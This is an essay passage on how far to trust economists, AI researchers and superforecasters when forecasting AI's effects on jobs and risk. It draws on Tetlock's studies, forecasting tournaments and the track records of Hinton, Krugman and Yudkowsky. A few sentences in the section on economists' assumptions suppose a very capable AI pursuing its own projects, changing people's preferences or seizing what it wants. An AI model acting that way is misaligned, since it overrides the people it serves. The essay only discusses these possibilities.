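Acemoglu's critics and supporters could agree on all the economics here and still disagree about the forecast. As Fortune summarises his view, the huge productivity gains that enthusiasts expect would effectively require AGI. Economists have no special means of predicting whether AGI is coming.

Ballantyne mentions that experts can stay within their field by making their claims conditional on whatever they borrow from other fields. An economist who writes that productivity will rise by 0.55% *if* AI takes over 5% of tasks isn't trespassing. Neither is an AI researcher who writes that accountants will lose work *if* employers use the models as fully as they can. Problems start when the condition is dropped, as it often is by the time a figure reaches a newspaper. Anyone who restores it can see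 which part of the forecast rests on the speaker's expertise.

### Radiologists and the fax machine

Two famous forecasts, one from each camp, failed on the part that the forecaster had to borrow.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Few people knew more about deep learning. American regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI products for medical imaging, and some match specialists at particular tasks.

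Radiologists did not become redundant. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, and the Mayo Clinic employed over 50% more radiologists than in 2016. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Hospitals and insurers still wanted a doctor to take responsibility for the diagnosis, and doctors kept ordering more scans. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

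Krugman's forecast, which LeCun's critics brought up in April 2026, came from "Why Most Economists' Predictions Are Wrong", a 1998 article in the technology magazine *Red Herring*. Krugman compared the internet's economic effect to the fax machine's and predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically, because "most people have nothing to say to each other". Enthusiasts at the time argued that a network's value rises with the square of the number of users, since each newcomer can connect with everyone already there. Krugman objected that most of those connections would be worthless. His conclusion was about the economy, but it rested on a premise about what people would want to do with a computer network, and an economist had no special knowledge of that. He later said he had been trying to be provocative.

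Both failures fit Ballantyne's account. Hinton was much more accurate about image recognition than about hospitals. If he was 90% sure that machines would soon read scans better than people but had no idea whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists, he should have put the probability of job losses at about 45%, which is far from "completely obvious".

But these two forecasts are filtered evidence, because people remember them for failing so badly. They show how a forecast can go wrong, but not how often AI researchers or economists are wrong. They also don't support LeCun's rule, since an economist made one of them.

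Outsiders could have examined the weak step in each forecast at the time. Nobody needed to understand deep learning in 2016 to ask whether radiologists do anything besides read scans, and any radiologist could have answered. In 1998, anybody with a telephone bill had some evidence about whether people have things to say to each other. The forecaster's reputation for handling the difficult steps may have discouraged outsiders from examining the weak one.

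### Who decides what counts as trespassing?

Ballantyne's critics doubt that fields have such clear boundaries. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who gets to draw them. Ballantyne lists Dawkins as a trespasser, and philosophers of religion complain that Dawkins attacks weak versions of their arguments. Smith points out that Dawkins has been writing mainly about religion for at least a decade, and sees no reason why the subject should belong to philosophers rather than clergy or sociologists. Several readers told Smith that many scholars of religious studies regard the philosophers as the trespassers.

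Smith mainly argues that groups of experts are largely self-appointed. Their members vouch for one another and deny that outsiders can judge them. This works well in many sciences, but it also lets a group occupy a subject it doesn't understand, which he calls *epistemic squatting*. One of his examples is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomists. For decades, he says, they built models that bore little resemblance to reality, cited each other and won Nobel Prizes, and then gave bad advice during the 2008 financial crisis. Other economists had been refuting them for years, but Smith thinks they stayed dominant until critics, including Krugman, took the dispute to the public.

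Outsiders can see whether chemists' recipes work, so chemists can't easily claim expertise they lack. A profession that forecasts the effects of AI will not face a comparable test for years, so its members' opinions of one another are weaker evidence of expertise than chemists' opinions of one another. This applies to economists, and equally to the AI researchers and writers who have spent years agreeing with one another about superintelligence.

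Smith also complains that Ballantyne counts the harm outsiders do and ignores the good. The mathematician John von Neumann contributed to economics, and a brewer, W. S. Gosset, contributed to statistics. In one experiment, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear that people would be willing to wear, and each group came up with more novel solutions for the other fields than for its own. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks against the advice of the main health agencies, which later adopted her view. Smith admits that many other outsiders spread nonsense about vaccines.

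His examples are as selective as the Pauling example. The safety-gear experiment rewarded novelty, which helps an inventor who can discard the ideas that fail but doesn't make a forecast more likely to be true. Tufekci is the better precedent, because she published reasons that other people could check, and the agencies eventually conceded her point.

A milder reply to Ballantyne is that experts in different fields are often *epistemic neighbours*, close enough to judge some of each other's conclusions. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone-marrow transplant, and the haematologist treating the patient rejects the advice because the patient can't absorb enough nourishment to get through it. The haematologist doesn't claim to know more about cancer, but shares the oncologist's way of thinking about patients and knows more about this one's whole condition. Rejecting the advice doesn't look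 like trespassing, and it gives the haematologist no reason to be less confident.

AI researchers and labour economists usually have different training and no shared set of agreed cases, and they often mean different things by "automation". But some people work close to both fields, such as economists who run experiments with AI tools in real firms. In the post *Economists, mobilize*, a former economist who now studies AI capabilities observes that many of the most influential researchers on the economics of AI have left academic economics. Someone who chose advisers by their academic department would miss these researchers.

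### The case against relying on economists

In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, Ferguson (2026) criticises both camps. He founded a software company in the 1990s and later directed *Inside Job*, a documentary about the financial crisis. He remembers believing that his company's website-building tool would free everyone from gatekeepers, and he sees the same naivety in today's young AI founders. One told him that deepfakes were no problem because people need only check that something comes from a trustworthy source.

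Ferguson thinks economists have a different kind of tunnel vision, in which they picture markets adjusting smoothly and dismiss anything extreme. He says the profession has an "appalling track record" because it promised that globalisation would benefit everybody and denied that deregulation could cause a financial crisis.

Those failures concern trade and finance, so they are weak evidence about how well economists understand technology. Ferguson rates political science, psychology, law, education, sociology and military studies higher, but cites no correct forecast from any of them. He also discloses investments in Microsoft, Nvidia and many AI start-ups. His call for all these disciplines to work together on AI does not depend on the ranking.

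A better reason for doubt is that economists sometimes misjudge the technology. In his July essay, according to Huxiu, Acemoglu grants that AI has done remarkable things in writing code and diagnosing patients from scans, but only in laboratory settings where the situation is clear. For code, this was already out of date, since AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Other critics, including some economists, think the problem is the profession's basic concepts. They use "AGI" in a demanding sense, to mean a system that could do whatever an ambitious adult can, including founding a company and running it for years. Economists traditionally divide what production needs into labour and capital. Labour means people, who can learn new work and make decisions but can't be bought or copied. Capital means things such as tractors, which can be bought and built in any number but can't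 make decisions. AGI could learn and make decisions like a person, and could also be bought and copied like a machine. Economists who classify it as capital will therefore tend to think of it as just a better machine.

The most familiar reassurance about jobs relies on the principle of *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because typing takes time away from legal work. The secretary therefore has work even though the lawyer is better at both jobs. But this argument depends on the lawyer having limited hours. An AI lawyer that needed typing done could start another copy of itself. If running that copy for a day cost fifty pence, no employer would pay a person more than fifty pence for the same typing, so the secretary could not live on the wage even though comparative advantage would still hold.

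An economist can reply that copies of an AI run on chips and electricity, and if those are scarce, using them for typing means giving up something more valuable. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary faces the same tradeoff when she decides whether to do her own typing. Scarce computing power would therefore push the secretary's wage up. The outcome depends on how fast the supply of computing power can grow compared with the useful work there is for it, which is a question for engineers as well as economists.

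Critics raise similar objections to other standard assumptions in economic models, such as that people are the only consumers, that their preferences are their own and that property is secure. A very capable AI might spend money on projects of its own or change what people want. If it were powerful enough, it could take what it wanted instead of trading for it.

Suppose a conclusion needs ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This is a good reason to be wary of a precise estimate from a long chain of assumptions, but the figure is too low. The assumptions are not independent, because if AI remains a tool under human control, nearly all of them hold. A conclusion may also survive when one of its assumptions fails. The same calculation applies to an AI researcher's forecast with ten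 steps between a new model and the collapse of the labour market.

### The case for relying on them

Economists' best argument is that technologists have repeatedly confused what a machine can do with what it will change. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Acemoglu thinks the same is true of AI so far. When people have predicted that machines would leave most workers idle, economists have generally replied that new work would appear, and so far they have been right.

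LeCun himself relied on this record in his argument on X. It is a guide to AI only if AI resembles the earlier machines, but it still gives economists a better claim to be heard than Ferguson's list suggests, because it consists of forecasts about technology and work. Given this record, people who expect a different outcome also need to explain what will be different this time. The argument about copies is one attempt at this.

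Economists also have practice spotting false alarms. Smith (2025), in *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy*, compares the belief that AI is wrecking the economy to a song stuck in people's heads, because they start to see confirmation everywhere. He wrote in July 2025 that each scare up to then had faded when people examined the data or waited for more, and that the story about AI killing jobs for new graduates "probably wasn't real". He conceded that AI might one day destroy jobs on a large scale.

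A year later Brynjolfsson's payroll data suggested the opposite, at least for young workers. So Smith's warning about confidence is sound, but it doesn't help much in predicting what happens next. He applies it to economists too, since he includes Acemoglu among the pessimists. Acemoglu thinks that AI will destroy jobs and increase inequality without doing much for productivity, and other economists attack him for it. In August 2026 The Economist called him "oddly unconvincing" and criticised his work on both AI and institutions. In *Extraordinary Machine*, Mindel (2026) sided with him, although she has long argued that the data behind his best-known paper are poor.

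A minority of economists do consider truly transformative AI, despite the accusation that none do. In 2015 William Nordhaus published a paper asking whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity", a point at which growth accelerates without limit. "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", a chapter from a 2017 conference, cites that paper. It was co-written by Philippe Aghion, whom LeCun later recommended as a guide on these matters. Charles Jones of Stanford has since modelled how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible paths for American living standards, one of which ended in extinction.

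The economist Pascual Restrepo, who has often written with Acemoglu, has a model of an economy with AGI in which wages end up tied to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. That is what the critics said would happen to the secretary, and Restrepo reached it with standard economic tools. He also argues that people as a whole need not end up poorer, which critics dispute. Economists often reach startling conclusions when they assume that AI can do everything a person can, and mild ones when they start from 5% of tasks. Much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers is therefore about which premise is right.

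*Economists, mobilize* argues that economists should help work out how fast AI is improving. Its author says that every capability trend is holding steady or speeding up, and that the small groups measuring these trends can't keep up with basic questions. Economists could run randomised trials of AI on real technical work, or track workers' productivity through repeated surveys. The author quotes a colleague, the economist Tom Cunningham, who gives AI a better than 10% chance of surpassing people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and thinks the profession should treat this as urgently as a world war.

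Ballantyne also recommends collaboration, which he compares to an *easement*, a legal right to cross somebody else's land. Experts are entitled to more confidence in an answer once a colleague from the other field tells them it sounds right. Konrad Kording, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, and the economist Ioana Marinescu have done something like this for AI and wages. In their model, AI speeds up mental work while physical work holds back the rest of the economy. Wages rise until AI has automated roughly 40% of the mental work and then fall, a pattern that neither field usually predicts.

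A listener who does not understand a forecast's model can still check whether experts from different fields worked on it together. Collaboration is not conclusive evidence, because experts may choose colleagues who already agree with them. Like novices, they also have difficulty judging whether a colleague from an unfamiliar field represents that field's views. Still, a forecast signed by both an economist and an AI researcher has passed scrutiny that neither could have provided alone.

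### Forecasting AI and steering it

In his July essay, "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", Acemoglu calls on governments to tax labour and capital equally, so that firms have less reason to prefer machines, and to subsidise AI that helps employees, such as a tool that predicts which lessons a teacher's pupils will find hard. He thinks the effect of AI on jobs depends partly on what people decide to build, which would make any forecast of that effect partly a forecast of politics.

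In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on X, and the economist Joshua Gans answered each one. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects the questions and answers. Acemoglu observes that people who say AI will transform every part of life often add that its development should be left to experts. He finds the two ideas hard to reconcile in a democracy, because he thinks democratic institutions should decide something so important.

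Acemoglu sets out four arguments for the opposing case: polarisation has damaged democratic decision-making; most citizens don't understand AI well enough to contribute, even on what they want from it; competition between companies, and between the United States and China, will push AI in a beneficial direction anyway; and the leaders of AI companies are ethical enough for the public to trust them within that competition. He finds much of this unconvincing. He says that polarisation can be overcome and that great challenges sometimes bring societies together.

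Acemoglu also wants to confine AI to safe uses and treat it more like a laboratory-made pathogen than an everyday tool. He suspects that companies have trained models to pursue goals that nobody can fully specify, which would make the models brittle instead of superintelligent. This is a question for AI researchers, and Acemoglu is an economist, but he presents his view as a suspicion, which is about as much confidence as Ballantyne would allow him.

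Gans objects that such walls would put experimentation in the hands of a few. He says this is the kind of top-down control that Acemoglu deplores when governments apply it to people, and that under it most of the public would never have come across AI. He would rather let people use the systems and deal with problems as they arise, much as societies have learned to live with human failings. He admits a conflict of interest, because strict rules would probably forbid his start-up. But he shares part of Acemoglu's worry, because somebody always chooses what an AI system should aim for, and at present people in the companies' laboratories do. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its models without anything like a public convention.

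The two economists disagree about values as well as facts, and expertise matters differently for each. Whether equal taxes on labour and capital would keep more people in work is a factual question that a vote can't answer. Whether a country should accept slower growth in return for more jobs is a question of values, not a forecast. People don't need to know how a model works to say they would rather keep their occupation than receive a cheque.

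Voters need to know what they are choosing between. A policy to protect jobs might cost more than it saves if AI can replace only 5% of work by 2036, or be far too weak if AI can replace half. Voters have to get estimates of how much work AI can replace from forecasters, and they should ask both economists and AI researchers which assumptions they have borrowed from each other.

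## Do credentials predict accurate forecasts?

LeCun tells people to believe economists about jobs, and Ballantyne tells experts to be cautious outside their own fields. Both assume that people forecast better about subjects they have studied. Researchers can test this by asking people with different credentials the same questions and scoring their forecasts once the outcomes are known.

### How to score a forecast

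The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared error used in the COVID-19 experiment. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Forecasters can get the overall odds right and still be of little use. Suppose 20 of 100 companies go bankrupt. One forecaster gives every company a 20% chance of bankruptcy. Another gives 20 companies an 80% chance and the other 80 a 5% chance. Sixteen companies in the first group fail, and four in the second. Both forecasters have good *calibration*, meaning that events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. But the second has a Brier score of 0.07 and the first 0.16, where lower is better, because the second forecaster's probabilities also separate the companies that fail from the ones that survive.

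Scores on different questions can't be compared, since anyone can score well on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with other people who answered the same questions, or with a simple rule such as always predicting that nothing will change.

### Tetlock's 284 experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts often disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would come next, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over almost twenty years he collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. For a typical question, the expert estimated the probabilities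 that something, such as a country's economic growth, would stay about the same, rise or fall.

On average, the experts Tetlock studied did about as well as someone who gives all three possible outcomes the same probability, a strategy he compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. They did not beat simple rules, such as predicting that nothing would change or that the latest trend would continue, and statistical models did clearly better.

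Credentials made almost no difference to accuracy. Experts with doctorates were about as accurate as experts without them, and neither long experience nor access to secret information helped much. Specialists forecast their own subjects about as accurately as experts from other fields did. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

The experts' style of thinking predicted accuracy better than their credentials did. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small ones. Hedgehogs explained events with a single theory and were reluctant to admit exceptions. Foxes combined ideas from several sources, qualified their claims and changed their minds more readily. Foxes scored better, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts about their own subjects.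 This may also explain the result on fame, since a guest with one bold theory makes a livelier interview than one who keeps qualifying their claims.

The experts in the study clearly beat undergraduates who had read short briefings on the same questions, although people often take the study to mean that experts know no more than anybody else. Nearly all of the experts had some postgraduate training, so the comparison between those with and without doctorates shows only that a further degree adds little for someone already well informed. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast five years ahead rather than one. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs covers one to five years.

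### Picking people by their scores

In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began running forecasting tournaments on world events. Tetlock helped lead a team that recruited thousands of volunteers and identified the most accurate, whom he called *superforecasters*. They made up about 1.5% of a group who had volunteered out of interest in forecasting, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). When researchers pooled individual forecasts, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for regular forecasters (lower is better).

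Superforecasters earn the title through their track record alone, so they don't need a degree in the subject they forecast. They also do better than the public on ForecastBench, which scores people and AI systems on the same questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the median answer of about eight superforecasters scored 0.111, compared with 0.145 for the median answer of about 49 members of the public. Lower scores are better.

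A popular claim holds that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts, who had access to secret information, by about 30%. This comparison is weak evidence against credentials because the analysts forecast in an internal prediction market, which works poorly with few traders, and the questions covered so many subjects that few analysts would have been specialists in most of them.

AI systems now provide a purer test because they have no careers or reputations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on one of the benchmark's preliminary leaderboards in 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in a contest run that summer by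 the forecasting site Metaculus. That gap is small enough to be chance, and it was about 20 points in the spring of 2025. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so choosing forecasters by their scores helps with bots too.

Listeners who want a probability can sometimes use a pooled forecast instead of choosing an individual. A study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms found that pooled forecasts generally matched how often events happened in 12 subject areas, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias (summarised in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)). All these methods work best on questions with clear answers that arrive fairly soon, unlike "will AI be good for workers?", which nobody can score. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* warns that tournament questions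 are much tidier than real problems.

### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants were split almost evenly between superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four months they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that their beliefs converged very little. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how the participants did.

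Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. The public probably spent much less time on the questions, so this gap may partly reflect effort, but it still fits Tetlock's result. On this evidence, a listener has good reason to trust experts and superforecasters over the general public, but little reason to trust an expert over a superforecaster.

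Individual participants in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assume either no change or a continuation of the current trend. These rules are hard to beat when many questions concern unlikely events, which mostly don't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend.

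The experts had an advantage on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
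| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups did badly. If each group were scored as a single forecaster on these four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. This comparison is harsh because it covers only questions with surprising answers.

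All four results in the table favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. Each one favours it by between two and four to one, which is a more realistic figure for the four together than the roughly 65 to 1 they would give if they were independent. They weren't independent, because AI improved faster than expected across the board and this raised all four scores.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters,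 perhaps because people choose fields whose prospects they believe in. A listener in 2022 who knew only that the experts were more optimistic could not have told in which field the optimism was justified.

### Forecasts of AI since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says that little earlier work had systematically mapped the views of all these groups. The institute plans to identify the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other subjects, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

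One of the panellists has already compared some of the forecasts with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these examples:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
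| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most panellists' but still far too low. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies came closest. When they predicted something within six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

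The executives' accurate forecasts are a problem for people who dismiss them because of their vested interest. The executives had a motive to exaggerate, but their jobs also let them see unreleased models and know what their companies were about to build, so here a credential did go with accuracy. That accuracy concerned the technology, however, and Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

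Academic credentials in AI were a poor guide to progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw something like it. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

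Todd chose these examples himself, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a motive to present progress as fast. He also lists his own mistakes, including a revenue forecast that may prove too high. He explains that when he made his early forecasts, he didn't know whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and extrapolating it would have been more accurate than his judgment.

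### Is expert opinion weak evidence?

Mizrahi cites Tetlock's study and others like it to support the sweeping conclusion that arguments from expert opinion are weak. He argues that an expert's opinion is good evidence for a claim only if it makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that experts in experiments often do no better than novices or chance. He compares trusting experts to trusting a watch that is right 55% of the time.

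Mizrahi also collects evidence that experts share novices' biases. The order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affects their verdicts, as it does other people's. An initial figure pulls estate agents' valuations towards it, and doctors respond differently to the same treatment depending on whether it is described as a gain or a loss. To avoid cherry-picking, he searched a research database for articles containing the words "expert", "novice", "bias" and "judgment", and reviewed the 17 relevant ones. But including "bias" in the search will mostly turn up studies of bias. Experts can also share novices' biases and still be more accurate, since a doctor who is swayed by wording can recognise a disease that the patient has never heard of.

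The philosopher David Botting objected that doing no better than a novice isn't the same as doing no better than chance, and this distinction holds for forecasting. Someone who knows nothing about a country's politics can still say that a coup there next month is unlikely, because coups are rare, and will usually be right. Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, replies to Botting that the two are the same because a novice can only guess, and a guesser is right half the time. But the public scored 0.145 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, while somebody who gives every event a 50% chance would score 0.25. An expert who only matches the public may therefore be fairly accurate, though the listener gains nothing by asking the expert rather than the public.

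Sources that are each right only 55% of the time can be useful when there are many of them. If 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 55% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. This is one reason medians do so much better than individual forecasts. Goldman showed that the independence condition matters, and experts who learned from the same teachers may make the same mistakes.

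The main reply to Mizrahi is that forecasting under uncertainty is not typical expert work. Structural engineers, for example, are usually right about whether a beam will hold. People become skilled when situations repeat and they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a labour economist may see only one technology like AI in a whole career and wait years for the result.

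The reply justifies most everyday trust in experts, but not in the cases that matter most here, because even if it is right, experts may be poor at judgments such as forecasts about AI and jobs. Experts are still useful on these subjects. An economist can reliably report what has happened to the wages of junior accountants, and an AI researcher can explain how a test works. Listeners can trust experts on these facts while giving much less weight to the experts' confidence in their forecasts for 2030.

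### Yudkowsky's record

If a credential is a poor guide, a listener can look at the speaker's past predictions. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined Yudkowsky's record in this way. Yudkowsky argues in his essay on screening off that authority should hardly count once the arguments are known. By 2022 he was saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel suspected that too much deference to well-known figures like Yudkowsky was making some people more frightened than they needed to be, and he was especially worried about newcomers.

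Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argues that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is clever and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He gives several examples:

- In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that very powerful nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and expected it to cause human extinction by default.
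- In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson he imagined a few programmers with little computing power finding a key insight and building an AI that would then rewrite itself. He suggested that economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.

Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since been central to AI's progress. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky's early arguments for extinction from AI had large gaps, although Yudkowsky recalls putting the probability at around 50% at the time.

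Garfinkel says he cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better, so a listener should be wary of treating them as a score. But the examples weren't trivial. According to Garfinkel, fear of nanotechnology was a large part of the reason for founding the institute where Yudkowsky went on to work. Garfinkel also stresses that the dangers of AI deserve serious attention and that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments. This advice fits the moderate version of the norm, since the record matters only to readers who would otherwise rely on Yudkowsky's word.

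Other people in the field objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. They said that researchers with spotless records have often never made a bold claim. Yudkowsky recognised early that advanced AI could be dangerous, when hardly anyone else took the idea seriously, and much of the field later moved in his direction. On this view, a listener should correct for his overconfidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually good at noticing important questions without being unusually good at putting probabilities on the answers.

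The distinction affects decisions. If AI has a 99.99% chance of causing extinction, then work on preventing deadly pandemics loses nearly all of its long-term value, because it would help humanity survive in only one case out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it loses half. Someone who accepts only Yudkowsky's idea that AI could be very dangerous could believe either probability.

A proper score would settle part of the argument over Yudkowsky's record, but his critics and defenders are comparing predictions he made on subjects he chose, often without a stated probability, and nobody else answered the same questions at the same time. A forecaster who had spent those years predicting that nothing dramatic would happen would have a better record on paper but would have missed the rise of AI.

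### A journalist changes his mind

Dylan Matthews made the opposite mistake to the one that worried Garfinkel. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he went to a conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He expected to hear about malaria nets, but found people talking about AI risk. He wrote an article warning that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping the poor and animals. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

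He went wrong partly by relying on credentialed institutions to tell him which forecasts deserved attention. He reasoned that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or had little incentive to try. He also admits to a bias against anything that sounded like futurism. In 2015 the case for powerful AI rested on abstract reasoning and extrapolation, which seemed unreliable to him.

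Matthews now has much more trust in the people who worried about AI early, and he cites their recent forecasts as well as their old ones. He says Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate forecasts at the end of 2024 of what AI would do in 2025, and that their main error was underestimating how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion.

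Matthews's admission is good evidence that the silence of prominent institutions is a poor reason to dismiss a forecast, but it is weaker evidence for trusting a whole community. Suppose a hundred small groups each make a bold forecast that has a 5% chance of coming true by luck. About five groups will be right, and each will look farsighted afterwards. Matthews himself mentions a counterexample, the Extropians, a group of futurists whose speculation sometimes went badly wrong. The newer forecasts about 2025 are more convincing, because luck gives no reason to expect the same people to succeed again. Matthews also discloses a conflict of interest, since he now works for an AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

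In 2022, Dan Luu checked many futurists' predictions, including those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong in both results and reasoning, as he recalls in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu has since examined the forecasts of Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic, and suggests as a rule that people who call something impossible are probably wrong if it is already happening.

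### Does a good record on AI progress carry over to AI risk?

The people Matthews now trusts were largely right about how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't show that they are right about its dangers. Predicting what AI will be able to do is also different from predicting how it will affect employment. A good record of predicting AI test scores supports the claim that models will soon be able to draft contracts, but it is much weaker evidence that law firms will stop hiring.

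The 2022 tournament shows how hard it is to use short-run accuracy to decide whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. Its organisers hoped to do this, so they divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

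The test may have been too weak to find a link. It relied on 38 questions, many about events that nearly everyone expected not to happen, and the participants' scores were close together. Ranking people by such small differences will put many of them in the wrong group by chance. The next questions will be answered in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped start the debate about AI risk, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

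## Do stronger arguments make more accurate forecasts?

Judging forecasts by their arguments is good advice only if better-argued forecasts tend to be more accurate. Forecasting tournaments let researchers check this, because many participants explain each forecast in a written *rationale*, which researchers can later compare with the outcome.

### What accurate forecasters write

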